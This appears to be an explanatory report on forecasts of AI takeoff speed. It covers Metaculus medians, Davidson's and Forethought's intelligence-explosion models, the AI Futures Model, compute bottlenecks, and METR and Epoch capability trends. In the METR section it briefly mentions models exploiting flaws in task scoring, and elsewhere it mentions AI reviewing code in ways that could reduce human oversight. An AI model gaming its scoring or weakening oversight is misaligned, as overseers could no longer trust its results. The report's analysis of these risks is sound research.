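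The median forecast on casens's question was 42.2 months in November 2024. By the second half of 2026, the median on Metaculus had fallen to 28.1 months.

| Date of forecast | Median, months | Middle half of the distribution, months | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 42.2 | 12.1–141.6 | 283 |
| July 2025 | 29.9 | 8.2–120 | 320 |
| October 2025 | 32.8 | 9.5–135 | 332 |
| Second half of 2026 | 28.1 | 8.5–117 | 357 |

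Forecasters have moved towards a faster takeoff, but the change is small compared with their uncertainty. The middle half of the latest forecast runs from under nine months to almost ten years. In July 2025, forecasters gave a 12.1% chance to an interval of more than 50 years. The group of forecasters has also changed, so some of the fall in the median may reflect new participants rather than new evidence.

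Forecasts of takeoff speed depend on the end point chosen. In October 2025, the median forecast wait for a superintelligent "oracle", usually understood as an AI that only answers questions, was 22.4 months, about ten months shorter than for superintelligence. Different groups answered the two questions, but a shorter wait makes sense if an oracle doesn't need a robot body. A delay in robotics could therefore make takeoff look slow on the main question even if AI had long surpassed people at research, persuasion and planning.

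The starting event, weak AGI, is even harder to identify. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick suggested in February 2026 that AI had met every criterion except the Atari game. But he credited three different models with meeting the other three criteria, while Metaculus requires a single system to meet all four. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) named the Turing test as the hardest criterion because it is the only one in which someone tries to make the system fail.

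Suppose superintelligence arrives in January 2030. Someone who dates weak AGI to the release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 will measure a takeoff of 59 months. Someone who uses the latest median forecast for weak AGI, September 2027, will measure 28 months. If no single system is shown to meet all four criteria until July 2029, perhaps because nobody tests one on the Atari game, the measured takeoff will be six months. The history of AI is almost the same in each case, but the measured takeoff speed varies about tenfold.

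The forecasts are also inconsistent. Adding 28 months to the median date for weak AGI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before Metaculus forecasters expect the first "general AI", a less demanding milestone, in November 2030. Medians from different groups need not agree, but the discrepancy is a reason not to treat 28 months as a precise estimate.

A more basic limitation of this question as a leading indicator is that nobody can measure the interval until superintelligence exists, so until then the forecasts only summarize opinion.

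In a related Metaculus forecast, the median for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.41% a year, with the middle half of predictions between 3.38% and 11.6%. At the median rate, output doubles in just under ten years, far too slowly to satisfy either half of Christiano's test. Only 35 people contributed, and their definition of AGI may differ from the weak version. The two forecasts are still compatible if AI capability advances much faster than the economy grows.

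### Human and organisational bottlenecks

A gap between capability and economic effect need not be dangerous. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than AI progress, will limit how fast society changes. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want researchers to ask how institutions could shorten such delays safely, instead of assuming that superintelligence will eliminate the delays or that they are permanent.

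The view builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. It leaves open the possibility of AI automating AI research, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to measure. But they see a growing gap between AI performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. This is evidence that the feedback loop is not yet running without people, but the tests covered particular models and need repeating as models improve.

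Kokotajlo and Kapoor's group could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same flat growth figures. The main question is whether the bottlenecks that slow useful applications would also slow harmful ones. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, pressed this point in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Narayanan. They discussed how regulated professions may take a long time to adopt AI, while illegitimate uses don't have to wait for regulators or willing customers. Cotra also feared that developers would use AI almost entirely for further AI research, so most of its effects on the outside world would come late.

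Narayanan expected the effects outside AI companies to be gradual whatever happened inside them. However, he agreed that he would substantially change his views if records showed AI companies rapidly giving their systems authority over broad areas of work, including team leadership, purchasing and large sums of money. Both sides would find such records informative, and this evidence could appear long before economic growth accelerated, though only inside the companies.

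### What revenue and adoption can show

Current business figures are better evidence of how widely AI is spreading than of how fast its abilities are growing. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news, relays an October report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. The shortfall suggests the company had been too optimistic about sales, but it is weak evidence about its models. It is also tiny compared with the growth in Christiano's test. World output is above $100 trillion, so 19% growth would add roughly $20 trillion in a year, about a thousand times the shortfall.

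Sustained growth in AI revenue into the trillions would be more informative, because it would support Christiano's claim that weaker systems transform the economy before the most powerful ones arrive. Low revenue is harder to interpret, because it fits both slow adoption of AI and Yudkowsky's expectation of ordinary growth until a sudden end. Profits are even more ambiguous, since a developer that diverted its chips from paying customers to its own research could report lower profits just as its progress accelerated.

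Adoption figures have a different weakness. A survey of how many companies use AI counts a company where someone occasionally uses a chatbot the same as one that has handed whole departments over to AI. Adoption can also reduce productivity at first, while companies pay to reorganise their work.

AI Forecast Ledger also reports a study in which AI coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because human review offset the efficiency gains. Kapoor and colleagues describe this kind of bottleneck. But a frontier developer could remove it by letting AI review the code too, which could speed up its own research and reduce human oversight, and neither change would necessarily show up in its sales.

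## Models that derive takeoff speed from measurable inputs

Three models calculate takeoff speed from quantities that could in principle be measured, such as the computing power used in training or the speed-up that programmers get from AI, rather than from sales and adoption figures. The models measure takeoff from different starting points, and some of their inputs are based on much better data than others.

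### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's 2023 report also modelled how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. The model links capability to "effective compute", the computing power used in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A developer can double its effective compute by using twice as many chips or by making its algorithms twice as efficient.

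The length of takeoff then depends on how much more effective compute the 100% system needs than the 20% system, and on how fast effective compute grows in between. Davidson's best guess for the gap was a factor of 10,000. He thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff and could grow a hundredfold. The resulting durations are

ln(10,000) ÷ ln(5) ≈ 5.7 years, and ln(10,000) ÷ ln(100) = 2 years.

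Effective compute grows through better chips, better algorithms and more spending, all of which leave public traces. It also grows through AI's help with research. Davidson guessed that AI able to do 20% of tasks in the economy would do 20–40% of the cognitive work in AI research, making that research 1.3 to 1.8 times faster. The effect grows as AI takes over more of the work, and in his simulations it shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

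The size of the gap is harder to estimate. It could be small, because human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and a similar increase in the size of an AI model would take about ten times as much training compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold gap closes in under a year and a half. But the gap could be very large, because AI is much better at some tasks than others. It might use its memory and endless practice to automate a fifth of cognitive work long before it could do the rest. People have probably automated most of the cognitive tasks of 1700 with machines that are far from able to do every cognitive task.

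The results also depend heavily on how much computation it would take, with 2020 algorithms, to train an AI that can do all cognitive tasks. Davidson's median estimate was 10³⁶ operations, but he also gave forecasts that assume a much lower requirement.

| Median training requirement | Takeoff under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ operations | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| 10³¹ operations | 40% | 70% | 90% |

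If the requirement is low, developers reach the 20% level while AI still uses a small share of the world's chips, so they can scale up quickly by taking a larger share. If it is high, they may have already done this and be close to the limits of current chip technology. So if AGI is easier to develop, it tends to arrive sooner and takeoff tends to be faster. Davidson's point that a fast takeoff tends to start later assumes a fixed level of difficulty, so the two claims are consistent.

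Nobody can measure the training requirement for AGI before someone builds it, but evidence about it accumulates. In 2023, Davidson thought AGI was unlikely by 2030. On this model, someone who has since come to expect AGI within a few years should also expect a faster takeoff.

The estimated takeoff speed also depends on the starting point. Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before the wider economy. When he measured from AI that could do 20% of AI research to AI that could do all of it, his probability of a takeoff under three years fell from 50% to 30%.

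### When progress accelerates without more chips

Davidson's later work examines what happens if the supply of chips stops growing once AI can do all AI research. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he and Daniel Eth argued that progress might still accelerate in a "software intelligence explosion", because better software would provide more and better AI researchers. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden then estimated how much progress such an explosion would produce.

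The outcome depends largely on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. "Software" here means every source of AI progress except additional computing power. Davidson and Houlden say software has doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips.

Let S be the level of software. Since AI does all the research, the supply of research labour is proportional to S. With a fixed stock of chips, the growth rate of software is

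g = constant × S^(λα − β).

Three effects set the exponent:

- α is the weight of labour in research, as against computing power for experiments.
- λ is below 1 if researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way.
- β is how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

When software doubles, the extra labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λα), while the greater difficulty of the next improvement divides it by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λα is greater than β. Davidson and Houlden define p as λα and r as λα ÷ β, so each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by

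2^(p(1 − 1/r)).

This is greater than 1 only if r is greater than 1. In the simplest case, p = 1, which means that twice as much labour produces twice the pace of progress. Then

r = 1.2: 2^(1 − 1/1.2) ≈ 1.12

r = 0.7: 2^(1 − 1/0.7) ≈ 0.74.

If the first doubling takes a month, the second takes about 27 days when r is 1.2 and 41 days when r is 0.7. The next three doublings at r = 0.7 take 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Forethought compares this very roughly with the current yearly improvement from software and chips together. But the improvement would start from AI that could already replace its developers' research staff, so an r below 1 gives little reassurance about the first year.

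With r at 1.2, the doubling times shrink so steadily that the equations produce infinite software after about nine months. This can't happen, so Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by a constant amount with each doubling and reaches zero at a ceiling, where no further improvement is possible.

They also think p is much lower than 1. Their median estimate is 0.3, because they give labour and computing power equal weight (α = 0.5) and assume that parallel work is fairly inefficient (λ = 0.6). Each doubling of software then multiplies the pace of progress by 1.04 if r = 1.2 and by 0.91 if r = 0.7. If r stayed at 1.2, software would have to double 20 times, a million-fold improvement, before the pace of progress doubled, compared with six times if p were 1.

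### Where the estimate of r comes from

The best data are on image recognition. Epoch AI compared the growth in training efficiency from 2012 to 2022 with the growth in the number of researchers and estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Davidson and Houlden start from the image-recognition estimate and make five adjustments to it.

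| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes more capable models possible | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| The supply of chips for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Earlier AI systems use up some of the remaining improvements | 1.2 |

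The final estimate is close to the starting point only because large upward and downward adjustments roughly cancel out. For example, Davidson and Houlden double r to account for more capable models. Small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying by about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. If the other steps stay the same, multiplying by 1.7 gives an r of 1.02, almost exactly the dividing line, and multiplying by 2.5 gives 1.5.

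Davidson and Houlden allow for values of r from 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance that progress initially accelerates at about 60%. Knowing the true value of r would therefore be very informative, but the public data are far too limited to determine it. They cover a single, fairly narrow field and use the number of researchers as a proxy for research effort, although researchers differ in ability and in how many chips they have.

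### Three years of progress in one

The forecast needs two more inputs. One is how much software progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the company replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, for a 900-fold increase in labour. Five AI researchers interviewed about this scenario gave answers implying that software progress would become about 10 times faster. Their estimates for separate sources of speed-up implied 28 times, and the growth equation gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, because earlier AI systems would already have made the easiest gains.

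The other input is how far training efficiency can improve before it reaches its ceiling. They estimate 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, partly by comparing AI training with the computation a human brain performs in 30 years of learning. They describe this estimate as massively uncertain.

They sampled the inputs many times and found a probability of about 60% that more than three years' worth of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years' worth would. A year's worth means total progress at the recent rate, half of which they attribute to software and half to computing power. Software alone would therefore have to make six years of its usual progress to produce three years' worth of total progress.

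In a rough calculation with every input at its median, an eightfold speed-up cuts software's doubling time from its recent value of about three months to 11 days. From there, progress accelerates for almost three months, but its pace rises by less than a fifth before slowing as r falls. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year, compared with four times in a normal year. This amounts to slightly more than three years of total progress.

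If the pace had stayed eight times as fast all year, software would have doubled 32 times. So in the median case, the acceleration comes from the initial jump, and the feedback loop is too weak to offset the slowdown as software approaches its ceiling. Lowering r from 1.2 to 0.9 in the same calculation leaves 17 or 18 doublings, or about two years of total progress, and halving the initial speed-up has almost the same effect. Whether r is above 1 matters more for the extreme scenarios. Ten years of progress can fit into one only if r stays high for a long time and the ceiling is far away.

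A company would probably keep adding chips, which would make progress faster than Davidson and Houlden forecast. But they also assume that nobody pauses to understand the new systems, check that they are safe or assess legal risks. Such pauses would slow progress and might prevent a catastrophe.

They also tested a version in which AI's help with research grows gradually over five years. The probability of fitting three years of progress into one barely changed, but the probability for ten years rose from 17% to 32%. This version starts from less advanced software, so they gave it a higher r and a more distant ceiling, and they attribute the rise to those two changes.

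### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, built its model around milestones inside a company. The first is the Automated Coder, reached when the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Next comes Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the original scenario has AI going from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. Davidson and Houlden's model gives roughly a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the scenario's median forecast.

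The AI Futures Project originally used the length of coding tasks that AI can complete to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. In 2026 it added the leading AI company's revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up that company's software engineers. It prefers coding uplift because the uplift an Automated Coder would provide is easier to guess than the length of the tasks it would have to complete.

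A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo, a member of the group, assumes that the current uplift is 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The remaining time is

log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months.

The size of the current uplift is uncertain. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees gave an average estimate of 4 in an April 2026 survey, which may well be too high. Starting from 4 instead of 2 shortens the wait to 13 months, and starting from 1.04 lengthens it to 44.

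The model uses these inputs to estimate when takeoff starts. How long takeoff lasts depends much more on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. The model includes estimates of how quickly AI's research taste improves and how much faster research goes with a top researcher's taste instead of a median researcher's. A survey of AI researchers originally suggested a factor of 3.7 for the second estimate.

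The forecasts changed twice in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also expected Top-Expert-Dominating AI about a year and a half sooner than before. The dates moved partly because new models had continued a fast trend in task length, and partly because Kokotajlo judged that an Automated Coder could be less capable than he had thought. He had assumed it would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

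In a later update, the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier. It also made the modelled takeoff somewhat slower, because the earlier version had left out the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms. Kokotajlo and Lifland still expect a faster takeoff than the model produces. Lifland's main reason is that the model omits AI's contribution to chip design, chip production and the wider economy. All the group's forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowdown.

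Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because the methods based on task length, uplift and revenue gave almost the same date for the Automated Coder. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since the same few people chose the parameters for all three methods. The group says it tried to choose them without looking at the results first but may have been subconsciously biased, and Lifland did see the simple uplift model's output before choosing his uplift parameters.

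### The compute bottleneck

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion, which Davidson raised, is that progress in algorithms may depend on large experiments. Past gains in algorithms came while computing power was growing quickly, so larger and more numerous experiments may have produced much of them. If so, a million AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would spend most of their time waiting for results.

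Forethought replies that more efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. It adds that researchers can learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. It also says AI researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and concentrate on methods that need few chips, such as prompting. These are good reasons to expect some speed-up, but they don't show how large it would be. Forethought lowered its own best guess for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 because of the bottleneck.

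The choice of formula hides much of the disagreement. Davidson and Houlden assume that labour can always substitute for computing power, with diminishing returns. If the two have equal weight, 900 times as much labour raises research output by a factor of √900 = 30, before any allowance for crowding. But suppose that labour and computing power are harder to substitute, so that output follows their harmonic mean:

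2 ÷ (1/900 + 1/1) ≈ 2.

The same large number of AI researchers then only doubles the pace, and adding more barely increases it. Economists told Davidson of a similar limit.

Historical data can't easily settle the matter, because companies added staff and chips at the same time. One of the AI Futures modellers estimated that since January 2023 OpenAI's headcount had grown about 2.3-fold a year and its computing power for experiments 3.7-fold, while algorithms across the field had become about ten times as efficient each year. If growth was steady, Davidson and Houlden's equations imply that with fixed chips

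r = α × ln(10) ÷ (α × ln(2.3) + (1 − α) × ln(3.7)).

| Weight of labour in research (α) | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 |

The same growth figures are therefore compatible with either a fizzle or a substantial explosion, depending on a weight that nobody has measured well. The inputs are also rough, because headcount includes sales staff and estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely.

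The modeller concluded that "cognitive labour" lumps together different kinds of work. More programmers are of little use once they can write experiments faster than the chips can run them. Better research taste makes each experiment more valuable, so a shortage of chips limits its benefit much less. If AI's taste improves quickly enough, progress could accelerate even after extra coding has stopped helping. This would weaken the compute-bottleneck objection considerably, but the forecast would then depend on how fast AI's taste improves, which is also poorly known. The modeller considered that rate the largest source of uncertainty about takeoff speed in the AI Futures Model.

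The AI Futures Project cites preliminary tests by P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves partly because of these tests. They are probably weaker evidence of how well AI can choose a long research programme, where nobody can check the choice for months.

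Training time is a separate bottleneck. If each new generation of AI takes months to train, progress can't double every few days. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain might cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. When Davidson and Houlden added this trade-off, their results hardly changed. The AI Futures Project's simulation slowed somewhat, which suggests that training time mainly reduces the chance of the very fastest takeoffs.

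### Erdil's forecast and Patel's change of mind

People who know these arguments well still reach different forecasts. In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett wrote that they doubted a software intelligence explosion would last beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress, while Davidson and Houlden expect several. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

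Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who hosted their debate, had recently moved in the other direction. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away. He expected such AI to fit so much progress into a single year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. His reasons included AI's rapid progress in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had accelerated.

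Patel's change of mind carries some weight because he had been a prominent sceptic. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he recalls having argued for the previous year and a half that models' inability to learn on the job limited their usefulness. He still thinks it naive to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work. A reader who used AI every day in a real job had objected that he saw nothing like what Patel described. Both could be right, because AI research has far more tasks with a measurable result than most office jobs do. The main question is whether tasks without a measurable result, such as deciding which problems matter, hold back everything else.

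However, Erdil's and Patel's forecasts are mostly about dates, and a late takeoff could still be fast, so neither forecast is direct evidence about r. Someone could accept Erdil's median of 2040 and still expect three years of progress in the year after full automation. Patel also reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo did not think their probabilities were very far apart, and that both considered even the lower one high enough to require serious planning.

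### What outsiders can estimate

Some inputs are visible to anyone who looks, while others exist only in company records.

| Input | What outsiders can use | What only a company can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chip sales, company accounts | How much goes to experiments |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Published models and their estimated training compute | Efficiency of unreleased models |
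| Coding uplift | Trials with outside programmers | Its own engineers' output with and without AI |
| Research taste | Tests on problems with known answers | How often AI's choices succeed in real research |
| r | Rough estimates from public fields | Research effort, experiments and software gains over several years |

Even companies can't yet measure the distance to the ceiling or the computing power needed to train AGI. They can only narrow the range of estimates as their models improve.

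The weight of labour relative to chips may be the most useful missing number, since it largely determines both r and the initial speed-up. For *AI 2027*, interviewers asked AI researchers how much slower they would progress with a tenth of their computing power, and they typically said 40% slower. In Davidson and Houlden's growth equation, this implies a labour weight (α) of about 0.8 instead of 0.5, which points to a faster takeoff. But the researchers were guessing, and a frontier developer could measure the effect by giving some teams a tenth of their usual chips for a few months and comparing their results with those of other teams.

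## Acceleration in public data: task length, capability indices and pretraining loss

Outsiders can use public data to check whether AI progress is accelerating, even though they can't run experiments inside a frontier developer. Three kinds of data go back far enough to show a change of pace: the length of tasks that AI models can complete, indices that combine many benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), and pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text.

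### How METR computes a time horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model would complete half the time. The model itself usually works several times faster than a person.

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, adopted in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person from about a second to more than 20 hours, and software can grade all of them. METR measures a task's length by paying professionals to complete it as quickly as they can and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has completed the task, a researcher estimates its length. Each model tries each task about six to eight times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons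 of Frontier AI Models*, and staff check for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring.

METR then fits a curve to the passes and failures. For a task of length t, the probability of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely, and it gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. For a confidence interval, it redraws the families, tasks and attempts at random many times and refits the curve each time.

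Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon:

h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about one hour. Those two horizons imply a slope (β) of roughly 0.56, and a curve that shallow predicts failure on 2–3% of tasks that take a person one minute.

A model with a 12-hour horizon is therefore far from reliably doing 12 hours of someone's job. The people METR times have little background on each task, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Success also varies across tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

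### Readings and doubling times

The table combines readings from METR's January release of Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026) with the figure for Opus 4.6 given in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Between those dates, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, so the last two rows are not perfectly comparable.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
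|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

METR originally estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (196 days, with an interval of 162 to 223). Growth has been faster since 2023, with a doubling time of 131 days (107 to 161) on the newer tasks, which multiplies the horizon by about seven each year. For models released since 2024, METR estimates a doubling time of 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year, but gives no interval.

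The choice of tasks affects these figures. On the previous suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

Errors in the human times matter less for the trend than for any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but doesn't change the doubling time. An error that grows with task length would change it. For example, if METR recruited stronger people for the harder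 tasks, long tasks would look shorter than they are and progress would look slower.

There may also be an error in the opposite direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from data how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour nine months later. Some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may have come from models crossing the 2-to-30-minute range.

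### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models that took different tests on one scale. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, it combines 37 benchmarks. The method comes from educational testing, where statisticians estimate the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

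score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one has a difficulty of 3, with a = 1 for both. A model with an ability of 1 would score 73% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. A model with an ability of 3 would score 95% and 50%. A third model that scored 27% on the hard benchmark must have an ability of about 2, even if it never took the easy one. Epoch AI starts with a large table of scores with many gaps and finds the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce those scores. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

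Those two models came out about 13.5 months apart, so frontier models gained roughly 18 points a year over that period. At that pace, the best model in April 2026 would score about 162. Todd reports an outside estimate of about 161 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that month, but says the estimate is probably slightly too high. Mythos was therefore on trend on this scale, although Anthropic's internal version of the index suggested six months of progress in two months.

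An ECI point has no meaning outside the index, and a rise from 130 to 150 need not matter as much for research or danger as a rise from 150 to 170. A different scale for ability could turn a straight line into a curve, so any claim of acceleration applies only to the scale used.

### Epoch's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

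Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric. One was a straight line, another used separate straight lines for reasoning models (which work through long chains of intermediate steps before answering) and all other models, and a third allowed a single bend. The other five could curve upwards: a line with a slight logarithmic bend, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

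A flexible curve will usually fit past data well, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early models only, compared the curve's predictions with later results, then added the next model and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the following six months.

For three of the four metrics, the data since 2023 showed strong evidence of acceleration rather than a single straight-line trend. Across those three, the separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. They arrived in late 2024 along with other changes, including more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with a score) and more computing power per answer, so the test can't show which change was responsible.

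Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, where a single straight line predicted progress best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on training for such conditions. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a modest speed-up.

The agreement between the other three metrics is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. A training method that mostly improved performance in those subjects would raise all three metrics together.

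### Similar fits, different futures

For each metric, several upward-curving lines predicted almost as well as the best one, because they differ little over a short record. In an invented example, a time horizon grows from one hour to 64 hours in two years. The straight line assumes a doubling every four months. The quadratic and the hyperbola pass through the same three points, at years 0, 1 and 2, so measurements at those times could not distinguish them.

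| Year | Straight line (in doublings) | Quadratic | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 | 8 hours | 4.8 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 2 | 64 hours | 64 hours | 64 hours |
| 3 | 512 hours | 2,400 hours | 11,600 hours |
| 4 | 4,100 hours | 262,000 hours | 69 billion hours |

The widest gap between the curves in the first two years is 4.8 versus 8 hours, which is well within METR's usual error bars. By year 4, the straight line gives tasks of about two working years and the quadratic gives tasks of more than a century. The hyperbola's figure is meaningless by then and infinite a year later. A six-month test measures how well each curve predicts the next few models, which doesn't show whether growth will keep accelerating.

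The causes of these trends matter more for forecasting takeoff than small differences in how well the curves fit the data. If a new training method raised the pace once, progress may stay fast without accelerating further, or may even slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January release, predicts that the pace will fall back in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing power and becomes harder to scale. Even then, two years of doubling every three and a half months would have made horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied.

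A late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running collection of brief posts, adds evidence for a one-off change. The slope of the frontier ECI roughly doubled in 2024, mostly because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models began improving faster, by a similar factor, only in late 2025. Nobody credits AI coding agents with the first speed-up, since they were not yet good enough. nostalgebraist asks why the second should have a different cause, when Anthropic could have scaled up the same kind of training later. The first speed-up shows that the pace can double without help from AI, though AI may still have contributed to the second, because agents had improved a great deal in between.

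### What happened when the tasks ran out

By spring 2026, METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models well. Estimating h, the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, requires some failures. If a model passed every task, a higher h would always fit the results better, so the best estimate would be infinite. Opus 4.6 did not pass every task, but it came close enough that its results on a few tasks had a large effect on the estimate.

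The top of the interval is less than three times the bottom for o3 (1.2 to 3.4 hours), but more than 12 times the bottom for Opus 4.6. At a doubling time of 131 days, the Opus 4.6 range covers about 16 months of progress, so you can't tell from one such reading whether development sped up over a few months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By early March she considered that forecast much too low, though she also refused to take the 12-hour figure literally.

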